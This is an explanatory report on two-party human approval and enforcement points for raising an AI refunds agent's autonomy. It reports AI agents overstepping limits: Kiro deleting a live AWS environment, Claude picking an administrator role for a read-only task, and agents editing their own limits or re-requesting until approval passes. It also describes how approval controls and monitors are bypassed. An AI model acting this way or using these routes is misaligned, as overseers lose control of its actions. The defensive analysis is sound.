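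The underlying idea of tying an approval to one exact action is older and has better evidence. European payment rules require the code that authorises a payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so changing either one cancels the approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar link using simulated attacks that altered or repeated an action after it was approved. Every attack succeeded when the approval was not tied to the action, and every attack failed against their gateway, which enforced the link. The tests involved one simulated approver, so they support using the digest but don't show how the rule works with two people.

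A person who wrote a request is also poorly placed to find fault with it. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing the company documents that agents read. The system does not let authors approve their own work, even if they hold the reviewer's role. It enforces this rule in the code that changes a document's status, not in the user interface, so users cannot avoid it by switching to another program. The software is publicly available, but the published experiments measured how well it retrieves documents and did not test whether this rule could be bypassed.

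For the refunds agent, the rule means that an analyst should file the request. If the team lead both files and signs it, two people have still agreed, but only one of them has reviewed someone else's request. In *ContextNest* the rule is off by default, and one line in a settings file turns it on. The same line presumably turns it off, so a company that copies the design should require two signatures to change that line.

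Being allowed to do something is different from being allowed to let an agent do it. For chains of AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions", which control what permissions a delegator may grant to others. An agent in such a chain may be competent at a task but unable to judge whether another agent is, so it may need to consult an outside verifier. The same distinction applies to people. The team lead may be allowed to issue a $500 refund personally but not to let software issue one. A company therefore needs a written list of who may grant which settings and up to what amount, and the approval system needs to check the signers against it.

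Tallam adds that a delegator can only pass on less authority than it holds. Taken literally, this would stop a head of customer operations who never issues refunds from letting an agent issue them, so the company should define the head's authority by budget. Tallam's limit held in every trial of a reference implementation, but the implementation has not yet been tested with a live agent. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework but report no tests.

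The remaining rule is that an agent may not request an approval that needs several people. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a major cloud provider controls more than 20 AI agents that help run its network. Changes to live systems need approval from several people, and only a person can request it. Over eight months the company recorded no unauthorised changes, and it detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. This is the only one of the four rules with published results from daily use, but the results do not show what the rule contributed. The agents could not change core systems or network devices anyway, so they would probably have made no unauthorised changes there even without the rule.

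### Where an AI system may take part

Some commercial products let the agent itself ask for more permissions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Salesforce has connected its chat service Slack to NVIDIA's OpenShell, which controls what an agent can reach, so that a team member can approve such requests. The agent has just run into the limit when it asks, so the request is specific, and the work can continue within minutes. But only one person makes the decision, perhaps while answering other messages, and the agent chooses when to ask and how to word the request.

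The agent can also ask again. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that kept sending requests eventually got a bad one approved every time when there was no limit on requests. With limits on pending requests and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The simulations assumed the approver's weaknesses, so these figures are not estimates of how people behave, but they give a reason to keep agents from starting requests for a raise. The company can still get the useful information those requests would contain, because the enforcement point records every action it blocks. An analyst reads that list each week and decides whether any of it justifies a request.

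A separate AI system may reasonably collect the correction counts and draft the explanation for the analyst. The settings should come straight from the system that stores them, because a draft can read well and still omit a setting. The explanation should appear below the settings, labelled as AI-written. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway similarly marks the agent's own explanation as untrusted and hides it until the approver opens it.

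An AI approver could be a valuable check on a long list of settings, because it doesn't get bored and can catch nearly all mismatches if it sees the exact action. In the same study, fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 98% of bad requests when they saw the exact action, but 30% when they saw only the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text that looked suspicious.

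However, those models had an easier task than the deployer and the supervisor, because they compared an action with an instruction they were given. A model cannot tell from request 31 whether the team lead will really have forty minutes a day, and it cannot answer to the board for a loss. The refunds company could use a model as an additional check that could block a request but not supply either signature. Microsoft's toolkit already makes this distinction. Kodathala and colleagues found that a model's advice could not count as approval at a stage reserved for a person.

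### Choosing the two approvers

Naming two people makes it clear who decided and ensures that both know the agent. But if either is ill, every request can stall, which tempts people to lend each other their credentials. The alternative is to accept approval from any two members of a group. Microsoft (2026) includes such rules, called quorum logic, in its toolkit. A group is easier to reach, but each member bears less responsibility, and a requester refused by one member can try another.

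The two people who sign may also not include anyone who can answer for losses. Suppose the group has two senior managers who can and four team leads who can't. Six of the fifteen possible pairs are two team leads. The company would do better to list managers and team leads separately and require one signature from each list, which leaves eight pairs, enough to cover holidays. A refusal by anyone should close the request, and a new request should state that somebody refused the last one.

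Both approvers at the refunds company are in the same reporting line, so they know the work well. But Tomašev and colleagues describe how a large gap in rank or experience, known in aviation as a steep "authority gradient", can stop a junior person from raising concerns. The team lead should therefore sign first, before learning what the head thinks. An approver from another line, such as the financial controller, would find it easier to refuse and would gain nothing from faster refunds. But the controller knows less about the agent and may refuse too readily, since finance would share the blame for losses and get no credit for happier customers. A sensible compromise is to keep the two existing approvers for autonomy increases below the ceiling and add the controller's signature for any grant that lifts the ceiling.

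The approvers may also work for different organisations. If an outside contact centre runs the refunds team, the supervisor works for the contractor and the deployer works for the company. Neither can give the other orders, and each organisation can keep its own copy of the signatures. But a contractor paid per refund has a reason to want the agent's level raised, and the two organisations have to trust each other's identity checks. If their contract promises that a person will review every refund, raising the agent's level would breach it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contract under which both sides accept the control software as an independent referee, so that an instruction takes legal and technical effect at the same moment.

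In a firm of three people, the owner may be both deployer and supervisor. If the owner signed twice with two keys, the record would look like two-party authorisation when only one person had decided. It is better to record a single approval openly, as *ContextNest* does in its mode for people working alone. An outside accountant could act as the second approver and judge the possible loss, though not the quality of the agent's work. If nobody suitable is available, the owner can wait two days and confirm the decision, which guards against haste but not poor judgement. The limits should then be low enough for the owner to bear the whole loss, perhaps $50 a refund and $300 a day, with an expiry after a month.

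### Emergency raises by one person

In most emergencies the right response is to lower the agent's level or stop it, which either person can do alone. A one-person raise makes sense only when waiting for the second signature would do more harm than the agent is likely to do. An agent that disconnects infected computers from a network may meet that test, since a delay of minutes can matter. A refunds agent will rarely meet it. If a fault at the payment provider charges 150 customers twice on a Saturday while the head is on a flight, the team lead could approve all the refunds in two and a half hours, at a minute each.

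If the company still wants an emergency route, it should write the rules in advance. For the double charges, the team lead could issue a grant that lets the agent return only the second payment on an order, up to $100 per refund and $6,000 in total, which stays below the ceiling. The grant would expire after four hours, and the team lead could not renew it alone. When it started, the system would send its full text to the head and the head's deputy, with a button to cancel the grant. The next working day, the head and someone from outside the refunds team would check every refund the agent made under the grant.

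The cloud provider that Malik and colleagues describe limits elevated access to eight hours. It also reserves "break-glass" access, its emergency route to network devices, for human operators. Other companies could likewise give the extra authority to a person instead of raising the agent's level. This takes more staff time, but the agent cannot then misuse the wider limits.

If the review concludes that the raise was justified, the head may formally approve it. Racioppi (2026) calls this ratification, a term from the law of agency, in *Mandato*, a system still under construction. The later approval is a new signed record that leaves the original entry unchanged, so the log still shows that one person acted alone for a time. The company should also count its emergency raises. If there are three in a quarter, either the normal limits are too tight or the team has found a way to avoid the second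 signature.

### Faults in the approval process

Each of the common faults leaves signs that somebody can look for.

| Fault | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People share an account | An approval while the account's owner was on leave; two approvals minutes apart from distant places | Register each key to one named person and remove shared logins |
| One person controls both credentials | Both signatures from one device; one administrator reset both keys shortly before | Give each person their key directly; make a reset key wait two days before it can approve a raise |
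| Approvers see a summary instead of the settings | The stored approval contains a description but no digest; approvers sign a page of settings within seconds | Build the approval page from the settings |
| Approval comes after the change | The agent uses the new limit before the time of the second signature | Make the enforcement point reject a grant without both signatures; record late approvals as late |

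Checking that two different people have signed is reliable only if the list linking people to keys is reliable. An IT administrator who can reset both approvers' keys can in effect sign for both of them. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a one-time code, sent to the person outside the system, when someone first registers a key. Replacement keys need the same protection, because people lose their phones far more often than they join the company.

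Late approval differs from the emergency route, in which the team lead acts under an existing rule, within set limits, and the head knows at once. If the team lead switches the agent to Level 3 on Friday and asks the head to sign on Monday, the change is an unauthorised escalation for the whole weekend. The head's signature can allow Level 3 from Monday, but not retroactively.

The approval software can also have faults. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of a website management system, describes two in the code that handles approvals. If the program failed to save an approval, it wrote a warning and continued, so the agent could carry out a destructive action with no record of who had approved it. Only one of the product's interfaces checked that the approver had seen the current version of the action. A company can test for both faults by making the log unavailable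 during a trial approval and by trying to approve an outdated request from every screen that allows approvals.

Common agent frameworks don't provide the signed record, so the company has to add the signatures itself. Kodathala and colleagues read the software of ten frameworks and found none that produced an approval an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as a yes or no in the agent's saved state, where anyone with access to the file could change it.

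Even a perfect record cannot show why somebody signed. If the head asks the team lead to approve request 31 as a favour, the digest still matches, the keys belong to two people and both signatures arrive on time. Blackburn and colleagues list collusion and coercion among the risks their design does not remove.

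## How many bad requests two approvers catch

The two signatures on request 31 prove that two people approved it, but not that either would have noticed a fault. A bad request is one a careful approver would refuse, for example because the daily limit has an extra zero, the evidence describes an older model, or the agent is not yet good enough.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how well people, alone or in pairs, judge requests to raise an agent's autonomy level. The nearest evidence comes from people approving an agent's individual actions, nurses double-checking medicines with each other, and a theft at a company whose transfers needed several signatures.

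### One reviewer and one dangerous command

The largest experiment is one Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

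The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

It is much less certain that approvers of a raise would do as badly as the testers. The testers were reviewing alone, on code that was not theirs, and mistakes had no consequences for them. They were also judging commands that interrupted other work, whereas the head of customer operations might see a few requests for a raise each year, each with a page of settings and evidence. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored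 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions in real use inside the company.

People can judge requests much better when the approval screen shows them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve agent requests each, half of them bad. Some of the bad requests looked harmless on their own, such as a request to send an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from data the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

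| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. In ordinary work far fewer than half of all requests are bad, so these volunteers probably had more reason to stay alert than most approvers do.

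### Whether rare requests get more care

Anthropic reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A request to raise an agent's autonomy level is more like a plan, because it is longer than a permission prompt and affects everything the agent does afterwards. The higher rejection rate for plans is therefore mildly encouraging.

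However, a rejection rate doesn't measure what share of bad requests users catch. Suppose that ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who rejects 30 prompts, or 3%, may have caught all ten or none of them. A user who rejects 39 of 100 plans may have preferred another way of doing the work, and any dangerous plans could be among the 61 accepted. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which requests were bad, as the researchers did in both experiments.

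There is reasonable evidence that too many prompts do harm. The testers' catch rate fell as the number of prompts grew. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

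But asking less often is not enough, because even early in a session the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

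People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group blocked 53.9% after a model let eight harmless actions through and left them with ten prompts, including all seven for overreaching actions. The third group first set their own standing rules, which cut the average number of prompts to about eleven, and blocked only about 40%. When this group saw a prompt for an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt.

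That last difference may arise partly because people who had forbidden a type of action never saw prompts for it, which left less cautious people to answer them. Still, these results don't suggest that fewer prompts made people stricter. People may relax once they believe a rule or a model has already dealt with the dangerous cases, and an approver who knows somebody else must also sign could relax for the same reason.

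### What a second approver adds

Under two-party authorisation, a bad request succeeds only if both approvers miss it. Let m be the share of bad requests that each approver would miss alone. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the two people err independently and 1 if they always miss the same requests. The probability that both miss a bad request is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² term is the probability that two independent approvers both miss a bad request. The rest of the formula is the additional risk from mistakes the approvers have in common. The table shows the share of bad requests the pair would catch, first with approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and then with careful approvers who each miss 20%.

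| Each approver alone | Pair, independent (r = 0) | Pair, partly correlated (r = 0.5) | Pair, always erring together (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 13.6% (m = 0.864) | 25.4% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Catches 80% (m = 0.2) | 96% | 88% | 80% |

Even at best, two approvers like the testers would let through about three in four bad requests. One careful approver would catch more than three times as many bad requests as that pair, or about as many as eleven inattentive approvers who all err independently. A company whose approvers barely read requests should therefore get them to read more carefully before it requires more approvals.

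If two careful approvers each miss 20% of bad requests, a correlation of r = 0.5 between their errors triples the share that gets past both, from 4% to 12%. The second approver then misses 60% of the bad requests that got past the first. Errors can easily be correlated, because a request that hides its fault well enough to fool one person will often fool another. At the refunds company, the team lead and the head read the same page, rely on the same analyst and would both like to save the team's time, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

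A second approver will also turn down some good requests. With the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 14.2% of good requests, so two such reviewers acting independently would refuse about 26% between them. This is tolerable for requests to raise an agent's autonomy, since the agent stays at its current level until somebody files a better request.

The formula assumes that each person reads as carefully in a pair as alone. Hospitals have tested something close to that assumption.

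### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found thirteen studies and concluded that there was not enough evidence that the practice reduces errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a 29% reduction. The researchers doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

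One explanation is that the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but the nurses checked independently in only 1% of those cases, and in 93% they shared information as they worked. The researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors. If the team lead tells the head that request 31 is "just the $200 limit we discussed", the head's check is no longer independent either.

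Westbrook's team also ran a simulation in which 82 nurses checked medicines containing planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs that had to check independently. One nurse caught 66.3% of the errors and a pair caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, a pair would have caught about 89%, so their misses had a correlation of roughly 0.5.

Some of that shortfall may come from reduced effort rather than shared blind spots. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs than when checking alone. She attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Independent double-checking helped experienced nurses but not those with less than five years' experience. Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one.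 She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and had no rise in errors over 40 months and 4,417 children.

ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* takes the opposite view. The studies it lists found detection rates from 15% to 95%, so how people carry out the check seems to matter a great deal. In one simulation, the second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it had one.

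These percentages can't be applied to requests to raise an agent's autonomy level. A nurse compares a dose with a prescription many times a shift, whereas the deployer and the supervisor have days to consider a request and no correct answer to compare it with. Social loafing and primed checks could still affect them, and the approval record wouldn't show either. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses do or do not follow the rule, notes that a documented double-check may not have been independent or attentive.

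### When every approver sees the same false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, three executives, including the chief executive, all had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. The thieves had tampered with Bybit's approval software, which came from an outside supplier, so that it displayed a legitimate transaction while the executives authorised a different one.

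The right people signed, but everyone who relied on that display saw the same false information. Their errors were therefore almost perfectly correlated, and neither a fourth signer looking at the same screen nor a more careful reading of it would have helped.

The signers could also have verified the transaction's full details on their separate signing device, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without doing so. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends checking the underlying transaction somewhere other than the usual screen and delaying large withdrawals to allow time for review.

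The refunds company has a similar weakness, because its approvers' devices do not display the text they sign. An intruder who controlled the approval page could show a limit of $200 and collect two valid signatures for $2,000. The company could catch this with a separate program, run by different administrators, that retrieves the signed text and shows it to one of the approvers. Request 31 leaves nearly a week between the second signature and the start of the grant, which is plenty of time for this check.

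### An AI system as the second reviewer

Two AI reviewers can also fail together, even when nobody has tampered with their screens. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that having one AI agent act and another review the action is weaker than dividing the work between two people. Approval by several parties works because the reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes, but AI systems trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. *AI Security Priorities*, their paper, is a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts. They have not measured how large this effect is, and they disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations.

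Anthropic's experiment is a strong reply to the concern that two AI reviewers would share a blind spot. Its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and a shared blind spot matters less when it is small. Two AI reviewers that both missed the same 11% of bad requests would still catch 89%, while two people like the testers would catch about 25% even if they erred independently.

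This reply is weaker when someone is trying to deceive the reviewers. A person who finds wording that fools one model can use it again, and another copy of that model will probably fail in the same way. The average miss rate is a poor guide to how likely the reviewers are to miss such a request.

Adding a person does not guarantee that someone will catch the commands a classifier misses. In the experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Attentive approvers might add much more, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

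Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's consent. A model reviewing a raise could similarly treat the team lead's approval of one limit as consent to another. Anthropic does not regard the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

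Precise wording should reduce this kind of mistake. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that AI systems do better at checking coding agents' actions when the user's authorisation states its scope explicitly. Request 31 already does this by listing each setting and its limit. The refunds company could use a model from a different developer for its additional AI check and have it compare that list with the current grant and the evidence. That model may still have some of the same blind spots, so both human approvers have to read the request as if there were no AI check.

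### Measures that the evidence supports

The company should keep requests to raise the agent's autonomy few, and review only a handful at one sitting so that approvers don't tire. It could collect non-urgent requests for a monthly meeting, as long as it doesn't schedule thirty for the same one. Each request should also state the combined effect of all raises since the last full review. For example, approvers may think a $200 refund limit is modest if they don't know that the agent has also been allowed to issue store credit since October.

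Each approver should also have information the other does not. Before signing, the team lead could read twenty refunds taken at random from the payment system, while the head gets the possible loss directly from finance. An error in the analyst's summary would then be less likely to mislead them both. Both would still read the full list of settings, and they should record their decisions separately before discussing the request.

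A few specific checks are likely to work better than a general instruction to be careful, as the wrong-patient checklist did. The team lead could look up which model the agent is running and compare it with the one in the request. The head could multiply the daily limit by the number of days between finance checks. Each would write down the answer, because a ticked box is weak evidence that anyone looked.

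To find out how many bad requests its own approvers catch, the company has to plant some, much as it plants errors in the refund reviewer's queue. Internal audit could file a copy of request 31 with a daily limit of $50,000, or one whose evidence predates a model change. The approval system must be unable to grant a planted request, even if both approvers sign it. Recording each approver's decision separately shows how often each one misses a bad request and how often both miss the same one.

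Raises are rare, so the results will accumulate slowly. If a pair catches all four requests planted in a year, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate extends down to about 40%. A larger company could combine the results for all its approvers, and twenty catches out of twenty would raise the lower end to about 83%. A company should tell approvers that it plants bad requests, because people who expect to find one have a reason to read closely. When both approvers miss a planted request, the company should find out what each of them looked at. If they relied on the same misleading page, a third approver reading that page would probably have missed the request too.

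## Making the approved level the one the agent runs at

The team lead and the head have signed request 31, and the grant for Level 3 starts at 09:00 on 1 December. The payment provider doesn't check their signatures and pays out on any valid instruction that carries the company's payment key. If the agent holds that key, its autonomy level is only a line in its instructions, and the company has to trust the agent to follow it.

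The signatures start to matter when an enforcement point holds the key instead. For the refunds agent, this is a small program that runs under a separate account. The agent can send it requests but has no other way to move money. The program compares each request with the current grant, then pays the refund, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it.

### One refund at two levels

Suppose a customer returns a $180 coffee machine on 30 November, while the agent is still at Level 2. The agent asks to refund $180 to the card that paid. The enforcement point then works through four checks:

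1. The grant carries both signatures, has started, has not expired, and nobody has suspended it.
2. The refund function is among the agent's tools.
3. The card is the one that paid. The program looks this up in the order records and does not rely on the agent's description.
4. The amount is within the limits for refunds without approval.

Level 2 requires approval for every refund, so the program puts the request in the reviewer's queue. Once the reviewer approves it, the program confirms that the approval covers this order, amount and card, then issues the refund.

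On 1 December, another customer returns the same model, and the agent sends the same kind of request. This time the limits are $200 a refund and $5,000 a day. There are no earlier refunds on the order, and the agent has paid out $3,900 so far that day, so the new total would be $4,080. The program pays at once. If the day's total had already reached $4,900, the same refund would have gone to the reviewer.

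The agent behaved the same way on both days, and only the grant had changed. The program also has to keep the daily total itself, and to check and update it in one step. Otherwise, two $180 refunds that arrived together could each be checked against a total of $4,700, both pass, and take it to $5,060.

### A proof that the ceiling holds

Zhang and Zhang prove what an enforcement point of this kind can guarantee. Their non-amplification theorem concerns protected effects, which are the results an organisation wants to control, such as money leaving its account. However much an agent changes after approval, every protected effect it causes falls within at least one ceiling that the user issued, provided that four conditions hold:

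- The enforcement point checks every action that could have a protected effect.
- The request it checks covers everything the action will actually do.
- All authority in use, including any that the agent passes to other agents, stays within a ceiling.
- The agent cannot alter the enforcement point.

In symbols, Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) is the set of protected effects that action aₜ really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state Sₜ. Req(aₜ) is the set of effects in the request, as the enforcement point has verified it. Pₜ is what the agent may do at that moment, and B is the ceiling. For every action that goes ahead:

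Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The sign ⊆ means "lies within". The real effects lie within the request because the request covers everything the action will do. The request lies within the current permissions because the enforcement point blocks any request that exceeds them. The current permissions lie within the ceiling, B, because the system cuts them back to it. An action that passes the check therefore has no effect outside B. Every protected effect has to come from a checked action, and the agent cannot change how the check works, so none of the agent's protected effects fall outside B.

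For the coffee machine, the actual effect is a $180 payment to one card, which matches the request. Level 3 allows up to $200, and the ceiling is $300.

The guarantee covers only the ceiling, not the level. If somebody tricked the system that sets the level, the agent's refund limit could rise from $200 to $300, but no further. To guarantee Level 3 itself, the enforcement point must also refuse any increase in Pₜ that lacks the two signatures.

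The theorem also does not show that the refunds are correct. An agent that paid $180 to customers who had returned nothing would satisfy it. The theorem applies to each effect separately, so an agent that is allowed to read customers' addresses and send emails could leak the addresses through two permitted actions.

### When a condition fails

Suppose the agent can also use a browser that is logged in to the payment provider's website. A refund made there bypasses the enforcement point, so it could be for $2,000. Only a later comparison with the provider's records would reveal it. The company has to close such routes by keeping every payment credential inside the enforcement point.

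Zhang and Zhang describe a case in which the request omits relevant information. A coding agent may edit a project and run its tests, but it has no tool that can reach the network. Its software then loads a network service without notifying the enforcement point. When the agent next runs the tests, the results go to an outside server. The enforcement point receives only a request to run tests, which the grant allows, so it applies its rule correctly but to outdated information. This can happen any number of times, and strengthening the other conditions does not prevent it.

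The refunds company would face this problem if a supplier's update added a $25 voucher to every refund. The request would still be for $180, but the refund would cost $205. The enforcement point can limit the damage by comparing each confirmation from the refund system with the request and stopping at the first mismatch.

An agent can also exceed its ceiling by delegating. The refunds agent is not allowed to start other agents, but if it could, and each helper started with a general finance login, a helper could pay suppliers, which the refunds agent's own ceiling forbids. Zhang and Zhang require that a helper have only the permissions that its parent holds and its subtask needs, so a helper that checks deliveries could only look up orders. But their theorem limits the kinds of effect, not their number. Three helpers that could each refund $5,000 a day would satisfy it, so the enforcement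 point should count all their refunds towards one daily total.

An agent that can edit its own limits can get past every later check unless the enforcement point detects the edit. The enforcement point can do this by verifying the approvers' signatures against the grant's digest each time it loads the grant. This works only if the agent cannot replace the program that verifies the signatures or the list of approvers' keys.

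If a company gives one agent several grants, each action must also fall entirely under a single grant, a rule Zhang and Zhang include in the full version of their proof. Suppose one grant allows refunds of up to $200 to the original card, and another allows $20 goodwill payments to any bank account. A program that combined them could allow a $200 payment to any bank account, which nobody approved.

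### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported on it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

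Amazon confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had been interrupted, but rejected the explanation. In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live production environment.

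The two accounts disagree mainly about the cause of the interruption. Both describe access that was too broad, and Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, though it calls this a coincidence. An engineer could have caused the same interruption by hand, as Amazon says, but an agent that works through a person's role inherits every mistake in that role's permissions without the restraint that often keeps such mistakes harmless. Shajari points out that professional judgement or fear of the consequences often stops employees from doing things they are formally allowed to do, and that organisations cannot assume an agent will hold back in the same way.

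By default, Kiro asks for approval before it acts, but users decide which actions need approval, so this protects less than an outside check. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which suggests nobody was approving individual steps.

Two-party authorisation of Kiro's level could have helped if Kiro had been given its own grant, enforced at a point outside Kiro. The deletion would then have failed unless the grant covered it, even if the engineer's role allowed it. Anyone who wanted Kiro to delete live systems without asking would have had to write that down and get two people to sign it.

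The same two signatures would have achieved little on a grant that gave Kiro "the same access as the engineer". Both approvers would have relied on what they thought the engineer's role allowed, and by Amazon's account it allowed more. They might also have approved Kiro to rebuild environments without realising that a rebuild can begin with deletion. A rule that applied only to agents would not have stopped the engineer from deleting the system personally.

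Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Having a second person review each access could catch a bad deletion even under a badly written grant, but it takes up that person's time. The Stack observed that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a peer reviews only the engineer's request for access, nobody separately considers what an agent will do with it. It works best to have two people approve the agent's level and to still require approval at that level for each deletion of a live system.

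The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported in March 2026, again citing the Financial Times, that Amazon also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and that only one of the incidents behind the report was related to AI. Amazon has therefore confirmed only one of these changes, the peer review of production access.

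### Permissions an agent inherits or changes

Letting an agent act as its user has advantages. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents build and run scientific workflows on shared research computers. Every agent runs under its user's identity, so it has no access that the user lacks. The computing centre can trace each job to a person and apply its existing rules without new software.

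The drawback is that the agent can reach everything its user can, and the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's own. Studio therefore adds approval rules. An agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Thareja and colleagues added this rule while trying out the system, because an agent that could write there freely might change its own permission settings. The agent must also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not yet removed the approval requirement for any type of action, because they first want evidence that agents can perform it reliably without correction.

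The rule on writes covers the right files, but it is too weak for a company with a two-party rule. Studio relies on each coding agent's built-in permission system, where one person can approve a write, and that person may already have answered dozens of prompts that day. The refunds company should keep the grant where the agent's account has no write access, so that one person's approval can't change it. Thareja and colleagues' case studies covered ordinary use of the approval process, mostly by the system's developers and their collaborators, and did not test whether an agent could bypass it.

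An agent can also cause an escalation by choosing broader permissions than an ordinary task needs. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, which included the billing access. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude was seeking power.

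Anthropic chose this one incident as an example of its classifier working, so it doesn't show how often agents do this or how often the classifier misses it. A fixed rule would be more dependable here. If the enforcement point lets the agent assign only three named roles, all read-only, it will block the administrator role every time, however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. The classifier is more useful for requests that nobody thought to list.

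Helper agents often receive more access than they need for a similar reason. The simplest way to start one is to let it run in its parent's environment, with all of the parent's keys. It takes more effort to give each helper its own key that works only for its subtask and expires when the subtask ends, but the company can then cut off one helper without stopping the others.

### Changes that make a grant stale

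A correctly enforced grant can still be wrong for the agent that now uses it. Zhang and Zhang match each of their six classes of change with a typical response. The refund examples here are invented.

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
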